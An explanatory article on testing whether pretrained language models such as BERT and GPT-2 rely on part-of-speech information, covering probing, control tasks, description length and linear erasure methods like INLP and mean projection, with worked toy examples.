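# Do pretrained language models depend on part-of-speech information, and how can this be tested causally?

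## What it means for a language model to depend on parts of speech

A part of speech (POS), or syntactic category, is the grammatical class of a word in its sentence, such as noun, verb or determiner. Many English words belong to more than one class. For example, "suit" is a verb in "Mary thinks that the pants suit me well" but a noun in "Mary thinks that the pants suit is pretty". A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. After "Mary thinks that the pants suit", it has to divide its probability between words such as "me", which fit the verb, and words such as "is", which fit the noun. It could use the category to do this, with some internal state marking "suit" as probably a verb and later computation favouring words that follow verbs. It could also rely on the words alone, without using the category, if "pants", "suit" and "me" occur together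 often enough in its training text.

The model's behaviour does not show which of these two accounts is correct. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) gave prompts of this kind to GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and sampled 100 continuations of each. On average, about 40% of the continuations treated the ambiguous word as a verb, with wide variation between prompts. Adding a word such as "me" after the ambiguous word brought the share close to 100%, and adding one such as "is" brought it close to 0%. Cues before the ambiguous word were less effective. "Suit" should be a verb after "these pants" and a noun after "this pants", yet some continuations did not fit the determiner. GPT-2's output therefore follows the noun-verb distinction, though imperfectly. A network that stores the category could produce these results, but so could one that stores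 a very large number of word combinations. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the model's internal states or change them.

### Tag sets

*Semantic Space of Parts of Speech* (2026) traces parts of speech to the grammarians of ancient Greece, including Dionysius Thrax, who classified words by a mix of form, syntax and meaning. Grammars of most European languages still have about eight classes modeled on his. Since the late twentieth century, linguists have debated whether the classes are grammatical or semantic, and whether all languages share them. Researchers who experiment on language models mostly set this debate aside and use the label, or tag, that each word has in a treebank (a corpus with grammatical annotation), so their results are relative to that treebank's tag set.

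The Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus, has 45 part-of-speech tags. In *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset*, Petrov, Das and McDonald (2011) mapped these and the tags of other treebanks onto twelve coarse classes: nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns, determiners, adpositions (prepositions and postpositions), numerals, conjunctions, particles, punctuation and a class for everything else. In "has taken", for example, the two words have different Penn tags but the same coarse tag, verb. The Penn Treebank gives every "to" the same tag, which the mapping places under particles, so "to" counts as a particle even when it is a preposition.

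Universal Dependencies, a later scheme for annotating many languages in the same way, has 17 part-of-speech tags. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) fixes that list and leaves finer distinctions to separate features. The scheme's inventory, given in *Counting trees* (2025), has separate tags for auxiliary verbs, proper nouns, subordinating conjunctions, interjections and symbols, which the twelve-class set lacks.

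Fine-grained part-of-speech tags encode more than a word's category. The Penn Treebank tags for singular and plural common nouns differ only in number, and several verb tags differ only in tense or agreement. A model could therefore depend on fine-grained part of speech because it relies on the distinction between singular and plural rather than the one between nouns and verbs.

The source of the tags matters too. Elkahky and Pitler (2018), in *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity*, compared automatic taggers whose accuracies on newspaper text were within one percentage point of each other. On difficult noun-verb ambiguities, the same taggers scored from 57% to 75%. Taggers have improved since then, but an experiment that uses automatic tags can still inherit errors on these ambiguous words.

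### Models and their representations

One of the two training tasks that matter here is left-to-right prediction, in which a model predicts each word from the words before it. GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models are trained this way. So are the models that *Pythia* (2023) introduced for research, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

A masked model predicts a hidden word from the context on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, the best-known masked model, by choosing 15% of the positions in a text at random. They put a special mask token at 80% of these positions and a random token at 10%, and left the other 10% unchanged. BERT had to predict the original token in all three cases. Without masking, a network with access to both sides could find the answer in its own input. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats left-to-right prediction as a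 special case of masking, in which the mask covers everything to the right.

Both types work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, or list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector using information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. BERT's base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

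A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighting of the 768 numbers, and the weighted sum measures how far a representation lies along that direction. Several directions together span a subspace. A linear classifier, the simplest tool for recovering a property from a vector, uses such directions. For each class k, it computes a score w_k · h + b_k, where h is the representation, w_k is a learned direction and b_k is a constant, and it picks the class with the highest score. With twelve tags, it uses at most twelve directions. Changing h without changing its position along those directions doesn't affect the classifier's answer.

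### Present and used

A property is present in a representation, or decodable from it, if a classifier predicts the property from the representation more accurately than always guessing the most common class would. The accuracy of that guess depends on the tag set. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses an English treebank in which the most common of the 12 coarse tags covers 31.76% of the words, and the most common of the 45 fine tags covers 13.22%.

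A model uses a property if removing the property from the representation, or changing its value, would change the model's output with all else unchanged. The definitions of presence and use both compare the actual case with one that did not occur. Presence compares an outside classifier with and without the vector, while use compares the model's own later layers with and without the property. Elazar and colleagues write the model as an encoder h followed by a classifier c, so its prediction for an input x is c(h(x)). The property matters to the extent that the prediction changes when h(x) is replaced by a version without the property.

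A toy model shows how a property can be present and unused. Suppose the model chooses between two next words, "me" and "is", on the basis of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The first summarises the neighbouring words. The second stores the category of the word just read, −1 for a verb and +1 for a noun. The output layer computes a score

s = 2h₁ + w·h₂

and gives "me" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Let h₁ be 0.5 and let the weight w be 0. Then s is 1 and "me" has probability 0.73, whatever h₂ may be. A classifier that checks the sign of h₂ recovers the category without a single error, yet one can flip h₂ or set it to zero and the output stays at 0.73. No later weight reads the stored value.

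If w is instead −3, "me" has probability 0.98 after a verb and 0.12 after a noun. The model now uses the category, but the classifier's accuracy is still perfect because h₂ has not changed. We therefore can't infer that the model uses the category from its presence in h₂.

Networks can carry values that don't affect their output because a token's vector serves two purposes. As Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) point out in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, the vector yields a prediction at its own position and supplies information to the vectors of other tokens. A category that other positions used in layer 4 may still be present in layer 12. A model can therefore use a property at one layer and not at another, so a claim that it uses the property should specify the layer.

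The clause "with all else unchanged" is also hard to satisfy. The toy model stores the category in a number used for nothing else. In real text, nouns tend to follow determiners and verbs tend to follow subjects, so editing the category in a real model may also disturb its information about those neighbouring words.

We can measure the change in output in three ways. In the toy model with w = −3, when the word just read is a verb and the correct next word is "me", setting h₂ to zero lowers the probability of "me" from 0.98 to 0.73.

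- Accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable word is the correct one, and here it does not move, because "me" still beats "is".
- Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct word, and here it rises from 0.02 to 0.31 (with natural logarithms).
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution before the edit, p, with the distribution after it, q, as the sum of p·log(p/q) over all words, and here it is 0.24.

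Accuracy can therefore miss a real dependence. KL divergence grows with any change in the model's output distribution, including an improvement, so a large value shows influence but not necessarily harm. Elazar and colleagues report both measures, as do Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*.

### The word read and the word predicted

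Studies often refer to "part-of-speech information" without specifying which word's part of speech they mean. A model may depend on the category of a word it has already read. For example, if "suit" is a verb, an object is likely to follow. A model may also depend on the category of the word it has to predict. If the next word should be a pronoun, "me" and "him" become more probable and "is" becomes less probable. A model could have either dependency without the other.

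The same network can hold information about both the word it has received and the word it must predict. In *Putting words in context*, Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019) trained probes to reconstruct a word's input vector from the hidden states of a three-layer LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. They scored the match by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect. For states that had received the word, similarity fell from 0.84 in the first layer to 0.64 in the third. For states used to predict the word without having received it, similarity was much lower but rose with depth, from 0.25 to 0.29. The balance therefore shifted towards the predicted word in the higher layers.

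Voita and colleagues found a related pattern in transformers, the architecture of BERT, Pythia and LLaMA. They trained six-layer models on the same data with different objectives and estimated how much information each layer's vectors contained about particular tokens. In the left-to-right model, information about the current word decreased from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next word increased. The masked model first lost some information about the current word's identity as it took in context, then recovered it in the top two layers. A tag that a classifier predicts from an upper layer may therefore belong to a different stage of the computation in BERT than in Pythia.

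The experimental setting determines which dependence a test can detect.

| Setting | Input at the position | Required output | Category under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, masked | mask token | the hidden word | that of the word to be predicted |
| BERT, unmasked | the word itself | the same word | read and predicted at once |
| Left-to-right, with the current word's tag | the current word | the next word | that of the word already read |
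| Left-to-right, with the next word's tag | the current word | the next word | that of the word to be predicted |

When a word is masked, the vector at its position starts with no information about that word. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) notes that the prediction always comes from the representation of the same input token, the mask. Any part-of-speech information in that vector must therefore come from the context, as an expectation about the missing word. The vectors for the visible words also carry part-of-speech information, which stays intact if the researcher edits only the final vector at the masked position. Editing every position at a lower layer removes both kinds of information, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing the expectation about the missing word or the parts of speech of the visible words.

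In the unmasked setting, the word BERT receives is also the word it must return, so one tag describes both. This makes the task much easier. On the same treebank, Elazar and colleagues measured 94.12% word accuracy for unmasked BERT and 56.98% for masked BERT. The task is also rare in training, where BERT must predict a word it can see at only 1.5% of positions (10% of the 15% selected for prediction). A drop in unmasked accuracy may therefore mean that BERT has become worse at reproducing its input, rather than at predicting words from context. Elazar and colleagues highlight the difference between the two settings because probing studies usually use unmasked text, while BERT's main training task masks words. For claims about prediction from context, the masked results deserve more weight.

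At each position, a left-to-right model reads one word and predicts the next, so an experiment can label the vector there with the part of speech of either word. Suppose the model has read "suit" and the next word is "me". Labeling the vector at "suit" with the tag of "suit" tests whether the category of the word just read affects what the model predicts. Labeling it with the tag of "me" tests whether the model works out the next word's category as a step toward predicting the word itself.

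Researchers have gathered five kinds of evidence on these dependencies:

- In probing, they train a small classifier, a probe, to predict tags from the representations of a frozen model, which establishes presence.
- In removal, they edit the representations until a chosen class of classifiers can no longer predict the tag, then measure the change in the model's output; amnesic probing is the best-known version.
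- In replacement, they give the property another value, verb instead of noun for instance, and check whether the predictions change to match.
- In ablation, they switch off individual neurons, or sparse features (directions, extracted by a second network, that are active on only a few tokens), and record which predictions suffer.
- In input tests, they leave the network alone and alter the sentence, for example with an invented word whose category only the context reveals.

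## What probes show, and what they leave open

A part-of-speech probe is an ordinary classifier that takes a language model's vectors as its input. Training one involves four steps.

1. The researcher runs every sentence of a treebank through the language model and saves each word's vector at a chosen layer. The model's own weights stay frozen, since further training could rearrange its vectors to suit the tags.
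2. Each vector gets the treebank's tag for its word. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the researcher has to use one piece, average the pieces or give every piece the word's tag.
3. The classifier learns from most of the sentences by lowering its cross-entropy, computed here from the probability it gives to the correct tag.
4. The researcher counts how often it picks the correct tag in sentences held out from training, and compares this with always guessing the most common tag.

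The simplest probe is a linear classifier, softmax(Ah + b), where each row of A is the direction for one tag and softmax turns the tags' scores into probabilities. For BERT's 768-number representations and 45 tags, A contains 34,560 weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds a hidden layer, giving softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative values to zero. With 1,000 hidden units it has 813,000 weights, so it can learn much more complicated rules.

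Accuracy gives most weight to the common tags. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of each tag's F1 score, so a rare tag counts as much as a frequent one. The two measures can change differently. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), which classified words using sparse features, macro-F1 rose with depth from 0.77 to 0.81 while accuracy stayed near 0.87.

### Where in the network the tags become decodable

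Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) made the best-known claim about layers in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They probed the 24-layer BERT for eight kinds of annotation, including parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

They located each kind in two ways. In one, the probe received a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights s_ℓ along with everything else. The average layer, Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, then indicates the depth the probe relied on. In the other, they trained a series of probes. One saw only layer 0, which holds word vectors without context, the next saw layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the "expected layer" is

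Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, summed from layer 1 upwards.

Suppose that layer 0 gets 89% of the tags right, layer 1 adds 4 percentage points, layer 2 adds 2, and layer 4 adds 1. The expected layer is (1·4 + 2·2 + 4·1)/7, or about 1.7.

Both measures put parts of speech first, then phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, which is much the same order as the steps in traditional language-processing software. The 89% in the example is the actual share of part-of-speech tags that Tenney and colleagues found already correct at layer 0. The expected layer leaves those words out, so the early position of parts of speech describes only the minority of words that need context. One of the paper's examples is "today" in "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is a television network. The probe first labels "today" a common noun, then switches to proper noun in higher layers.

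The two measures put the tasks in the same order but point to different layers. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The order is also an average, and in individual sentences a semantic decision sometimes came before a grammatical one. Tenney and colleagues noted that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it, and they did not claim that BERT carries out steps in this order.

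Recent work on left-to-right models has not located the stages any more precisely. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for seven properties, including about 17 part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger, and estimated the layers at which one level of structure gives way to the next. When the data were resampled, the 95% interval for the first boundary ran from layer 2 to layer 24 in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, and from layer 3 to layer 62 in Llama-3-70B. In Qwen1.5-14B, however, the first boundary stayed at layer 2. The boundaries are based on all seven properties together, so they do not locate parts of speech in particular, but intervals as wide as those for the Llama models give little support to a fixed sequence of stages.

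Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, compared changes in representations with changes in performance. They trained Llama-3-8B further on text in which they had replaced nouns, verbs or adjectives with related words (such as "hurried" for "ran"). Replacing verbs gave the best average accuracy on later classification tasks in six of eight settings. But the versions that improved most were not necessarily those whose representations had changed most, as measured by linear probes and by similarity between representations. This evidence is indirect, since the experiment altered the training text rather than the category itself, but it is a reason not to treat a change in representations as a stand-in for a change in behaviour.

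### Random tags as a control

A probe with 97% accuracy may rely mostly on word identity rather than on information about grammatical category in the vector. Most words nearly always take the same tag, so if the vector identifies the word, the probe can score well by learning a lookup table from words to tags.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this. They drew a random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Run" might become a determiner throughout the corpus. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in the treebank, so that the random task resembled the real one in its mix of labels. Grammar is no help with such tags, and the probe has to memorise them word by word. The control-task gap is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy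 on random ones. (Hewitt and Liang call it selectivity.)

They ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent model that preceded BERT, with 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
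| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on real tags. The large MLP also reaches 92.8% on random tags, so it can learn an arbitrary label for nearly every word, and its 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence of how the vectors represent category. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowers its real-tag accuracy by a tenth of a point and almost quadruples the gap between real-tag and random-tag accuracy. Dropout, a common way of constraining a network by switching off random inputs during training, did not reliably help the MLPs.

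The ranking of layers can also depend on the choice of score. ELMo's first layer gives slightly better tagging accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second has a larger gap between accuracy on real and random tags, 31.4 points against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe predict both kinds of tag.

Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but the method has drawn criticism. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), point out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real text, whereas a control task gives it the same tag every time. The best way to solve the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words. That makes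 it an odd baseline for part-of-speech tagging, where the difficult part is words with more than one category.

The other objection is that the control score depends partly on the vectors as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that extracts tags by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By the control-task criterion it was the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The criterion relies on the assumption that the representation holds nothing about the random tags, so any success in predicting them comes from the probe. But a random tag is a function of the word, so a vector that identifies the word also determines its random tag. It seems fair to keep using the gap between the two scores to compare probes on the same vectors, but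 to be more careful with it as a measure of what the vectors hold.

### How much information, and how easy to extract

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic problem. Let T be the tag of a word, S the sentence with that word marked, and R the model's representation of the word. The mutual information I(T; R) is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Since the model computes R from S alone, the data-processing inequality applies:

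I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

The sentence S determines the model's vector R, so S and R together carry exactly I(T; S) bits about the tag T. The pair carries at least as much information about the tag as R alone, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). The two are equal if the model never maps two different sentences to the same vector.

Because a representation is computed from the sentence, it never contains more information about the tags than the sentence does. Pretraining therefore cannot give BERT more tag information than the sentence already has. Even an untrained network would keep all of that information, provided it gave different sentences different vectors. Hewitt and Liang accept much the same premise when they write that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data could learn any task from a lossless encoding.

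What a probe supplies is a lower bound. If H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the vector, and CE is the probe's cross-entropy on the same kind of text, both in bits, then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − CE.

If the entropy of the part-of-speech tags, H(T), is 3.0 bits, a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.8 bits shows that the representations carry at least 2.2 bits of information about the tags. A better probe, with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, raises that lower bound to 2.7. On this view, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can because it gives the tightest bound, whereas control tasks are a reason to prefer a restricted probe.

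Of the two recommended probes, the strong one estimates how much information the vector contains, and the restricted one tests how accessible that information is. Accessibility is more relevant to whether the model uses the information, because the layers above have a fixed form and limited capacity and can't do everything an ideal decoder could.

Description length measures how accessible part-of-speech information is in a model's vectors. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the tags to someone who already has the vectors. In one version, the sender transmits the tags in blocks. The first block is uncompressed and takes log₂K bits per tag, where K is the number of possible tags. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the tags sent so far and use its probabilities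 to compress the next block. Each tag now takes −log₂p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct tag. They retrain after every block. A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early, which reduces the total.

In an example with invented numbers, a sender has 800 tags to transmit. There are four possible tags, so each takes 2 bits uncompressed.

| Tags sent | Bits per tag, real tags | Bits per tag, random tags |
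|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 201–400 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 401–800 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total bits | 500 | 760 |

In the last block the probe does equally well on both kinds of tag, so its final performance alone would reveal no difference. The totals show that the random tags took far more examples to learn. Without compression, each kind would take 1,600 bits.

Hewitt and Liang had seen a sign of the same effect. When they trained probes on fewer sentences, the gap between accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and accuracy on random ones widened, which suggests that real tags take fewer examples to learn. Voita and Titov tested their measure, description length, on the same task with a two-hidden-layer MLP, a probe known to have a small gap. They argue that using description length removes the need to tune the probe.

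However, none of this shows that a model uses the property. In the toy model with w = 0, the category's description length would be about as short as possible, even though the category has no effect on the model's output. A property that is easy to extract is still a better candidate for use than one that takes a large network to recover.

### Information that the task does not need

Trained networks can encode properties that their task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a grammatical property such as tense was held constant and so could not help with the answer. Probes recovered the property anyway. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with, rather than from the training task. In synthetic tasks, probes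 recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even when it occurred in the data as random noise.

That experiment shows that a model can encode a property without its task having required it. It does not suggest that language models ignore parts of speech because, unlike tense in the experiment, a word's part of speech plausibly helps to predict its neighbours.

Something similar happens in current models that take images as well as text. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three such models simple scenes and asked for a one-word answer to questions like "is there a blue sphere?". Linear probes on the hidden states recovered the sphere's material and size, which the question had not mentioned, and the colours and number of the other objects. Accuracy was close to the maximum for almost everything except the sphere's position. The scores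 for "yes" and "no", by contrast, mostly carried information that affected the answer. Keeping the rest is useful to a general-purpose model because the next question might be about it. The architecture also makes this easy, because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied information that the model needed to answer, which is a more serious case than unneeded information. The prompts assigned a word to each of two keys, for example "apple" to KEY1 and then "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each assignment, and then asked for KEY1. The filler repeated the competing word twelve times. There were about 50 candidate words, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

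With 256 filler tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word in 20% of trials. The researchers trained a linear probe on half of the trials, using the final-layer vector at the point where the model had to answer. They then tested it on the trials in the other half where the model chose a wrong candidate. The probe picked the right word 74% of the time, compared with 8% at a middle layer and 2% at the input layer. With 512 filler tokens, the model was never right, but the final-layer probe picked the right word 39% of the time.

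In Karim and colleagues' experiment, a linear readout of the final vector could get the answer right when the model's own output layer got it wrong. We therefore can't infer the model's accuracy from a probe's, even one step before the output. For parts of speech, the equivalent would be a probe correctly reading "suit" as a verb from a vector while the model goes on to predict "is". Karim and colleagues describe the answer as present but not used. This slightly overstates the result, because on the trials the model got wrong, the right word may still have gained probability without overtaking the wrong one, which would already count as use.

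### Reconstructing the vector from its features

Standard probes also do not measure how much of a vector a property accounts for, and they have trouble separating category from word identity. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address both problems with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction and predicts the model's vector from linguistic features.

The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its error measure is unexplained variance (1 − R²), the share of variation in the vectors that the features fail to predict. The researchers fit the regression with all the features, then remove one group, refit it and record how much the error rises. If removing syntax raised the error from 0.50 to 0.55, syntax would contribute 0.05 that the word features could not replace.

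For BERT, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. The word features were fastText vectors, which don't vary with context. The syntactic features were the part of speech, the grammatical relation, the depth of the word in the parse tree, the depth of the tree, the word's position and the length of the sentence. Removing either group raised the error at every layer, though removing the word features raised it more. They conclude that word identity can't fully account for the syntactic information in BERT.

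The conclusion is weaker for parts of speech. The syntactic group combines the tag with quantities such as the word's position, which BERT receives as part of its input, and the extra contribution could come largely from those. The word features are also an imperfect control. A linear classifier predicted the part of speech from the fastText vectors with only 62.8% accuracy, so the vectors probably miss some of what a word's identity reveals about its usual category, and that information would then count as syntax. A better test would remove only the tag and use a stronger set of word features.

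Differences in measured contribution between groups can also partly reflect how many dimensions each group has. In a speech model, cutting the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their measured contribution to about 57% of its original size.

The method's clearest result comes from a speech model that the researchers had trained to identify speakers. Speech sounds could still be decoded from its top layers, but they explained almost none of the variance there. A probe can therefore succeed by picking up a very small part of a vector. The model may still use that part. Its output layer may put a large weight on a direction in which the vectors hardly vary, and ignore one in which they vary a lot. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding probe, like an ordinary probe, is only observational.

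### What follows from success and from failure

The data-processing inequality is more helpful when applied to the other end of the network. If the output Y depends on the sentence only through R, then

I(T; Y) ≤ I(T; R).

If R contained no information about parts of speech, the model could not use that information there to produce its output. A probe's failure is therefore more informative than its success, but only if the failure indicates that the information is absent.

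A linear probe's failure does not show that a layer lacks part-of-speech information. Suppose that two numbers in a vector are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and that a word is a verb when they agree and a noun when they differ. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives both categories a probability of one half for every word. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them perfectly, and so could a later layer of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, lists "low accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the inappropriate uses of probing. A probe's failure is evidence, though not proof, that the model does not use part-of-speech information when the probe is nonlinear, has plenty of training data and succeeds with the same settings on another layer or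 property.

The inequality also requires that the input affect the output only through R. This is true of the final-layer vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. In lower layers, the vectors of other words also feed into the prediction. If a probe can't find the category of "suit" in that word's layer 4 vector, the model may still have stored it in the vector of a neighbouring word.

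A successful probe shows that the category is present in the vector. Success with a restricted probe, or a short description length, also shows that the category is easy to extract. Barez and colleagues recommend treating such results as hypotheses for causal tests. Higher probe accuracy doesn't identify the properties that matter most to the model, since Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe recovers a property from BERT and how much BERT's predictions worsen when that property is removed. A researcher has to change the vector to find out whether the model relies on the category.

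## How a category is removed from a model's representations

To remove part of speech from a representation, a researcher replaces the vector x with an edited vector r(x) from which classifiers can no longer predict the tag. The edit should otherwise change x as little as possible. Setting every vector to zero, for example, would remove the tag along with everything else, so the model's predictions would collapse whether or not they depended on part of speech.

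The methods that researchers have applied to parts of speech are mostly linear. They multiply x by a fixed matrix, sometimes adding a constant, and they hide the tag from linear classifiers only. (Nonlinear methods exist too, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes one.)

### An example with two numbers

Suppose that a word's representation has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that nouns and verbs are equally common. Let z be +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb. Let a and b be two other properties of the word, unrelated to its category and to each other, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The representation stores

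x₁ = z + a
x₂ = a + b

The mean noun vector is (1, 0) and the mean verb vector is (−1, 0). Within each class, the covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Over all words, the difference between the two class means adds 1 to the variance of x₁, so the total covariance matrix Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

Only x₁ contains the category. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ is right for 84% of words. Adding x₂ improves the classifier, because x₂ contains a, the noise in x₁. The sign of 2x₁ − x₂, which equals 2z + a − b, gives the right category for 92% of words, the most that any classifier can achieve on these data. The best classifier's weight vector therefore points along (2, −1), so it uses x₂ even though x₂ alone carries no information about whether a word is a noun or a verb.

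### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a five-step procedure for removing a category from a model's representations. In their experiments they removed gender, but they mention part of speech as another possible target.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the tag from the d numbers in x, and call its weight matrix A.
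2. Find the nullspace of A, which is the set of all vectors v with Av = 0. For such vectors, the classifier's scores depend only on its constants, so it gives them all the same answer.
3. Compute the matrix P that moves every vector to the nearest point in the nullspace. If A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A (a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix), then P = I − A⁺A, and APx = 0 for every x.
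4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. If it still predicts the tag better than always guessing the most common one, project the vectors onto its nullspace too.
5. Stop when a new classifier does about as well as the majority guess. The product of all the projections is the removal matrix.

Step 4 is necessary because each projection removes only the directions that one classifier used, and another classifier may recover the tag from other directions. Each new classifier uses directions perpendicular to the earlier ones if training starts from zero weights and follows the gradient of a convex loss. Each update then adds multiples of the training vectors to the weights. After the first projection, those vectors all lie in the first nullspace, so the new weights do too. The order of the projections therefore doesn't matter, and their product is itself a projection, onto the intersection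 of all the nullspaces. But rounding errors build up as the matrices are multiplied, so the published code recomputes this intersection in every round.

In the two-number example, the first classifier has the direction (2, −1), and the projection matrix P has rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). P moves the mean noun from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4) and the mean verb to (−0.2, −0.4). The old classifier now gives every word a score of zero. But the two means still differ, so a new classifier can use a word's position along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). That position is proportional to z + 3a + 2b, which still depends weakly on the category. The new classifier is right for 61% of words, compared with 50% for guessing, so INLP needs a second round. The data now lie on a single line, which leaves the second classifier only one possible direction. Projecting it out sends every word to (0, 0), which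 removes a and b as well as the category.

Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so a second round doesn't remove them all, but the number each round can remove grows with the number of tags. For k tags, A has k rows, and making all k scores constant imposes up to k conditions on the vector, so each round can remove up to k dimensions. (With two tags, one row is enough.) At that rate, 64 rounds with twelve coarse tags would remove all 768 dimensions of BERT-base, and 17 rounds with the 45 Penn Treebank tags would leave only three.

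The stopping rule relies on accuracy, so it can miss leftover information about rare tags. If that information raises a word's predicted probability of being a numeral from 2% to 5%, numeral is still not the most probable tag, so only cross-entropy would reveal the difference.

### Why INLP needs so many rounds

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions encode gender.

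In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) removed a single direction from the same kind of vectors and brought a linear classifier's accuracy down to almost 50%. With INLP, accuracy was still above that level after 20 directions had been removed. INLP seems to have taken many rounds because it was choosing the wrong directions.

Their analysis of linear regression explains why. Let X be the matrix of centred representations, with one row per word, and let y be the list of labels. The regression weights that predict y best are

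(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and INLP deletes this direction. To make y unpredictable, however, one has to delete Xᵀy, which is the covariance between the representations and the label. The two differ by the factor (XᵀX)⁻¹, which adjusts the weights for correlations among the numbers in the representation. In the example, Xᵀy points along (1, 0), the direction in which the classes really differ. The adjustment turns it to (2, −1) because x₂ helps to cancel the noise in x₁. This is a good way to predict the category and a poor way to delete it.

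A support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier used in the GloVe experiments, has a further problem. It separates two classes by the widest possible gap, so its direction depends only on the words nearest the gap. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that words deep inside each class therefore have no influence on the projection. Projecting along the SVM's direction makes the outlines of the two classes overlap, but most of their members can remain easy to tell apart if they are concentrated in different places within those outlines.

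### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues' alternative, mean projection, uses every word. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂, they take w = μ₁ − μ₂ and delete the component of x in that direction:

r(x) = x − ((x·w)/(w·w)) w.

Both classes then have the same mean. In the example, w is (2, 0), so mean projection maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). Only a + b remains, which contains no information about the category, and the edit removes one dimension instead of two. The mean squared change, the average squared distance between x and r(x), is the variance of x₁, which is 2.

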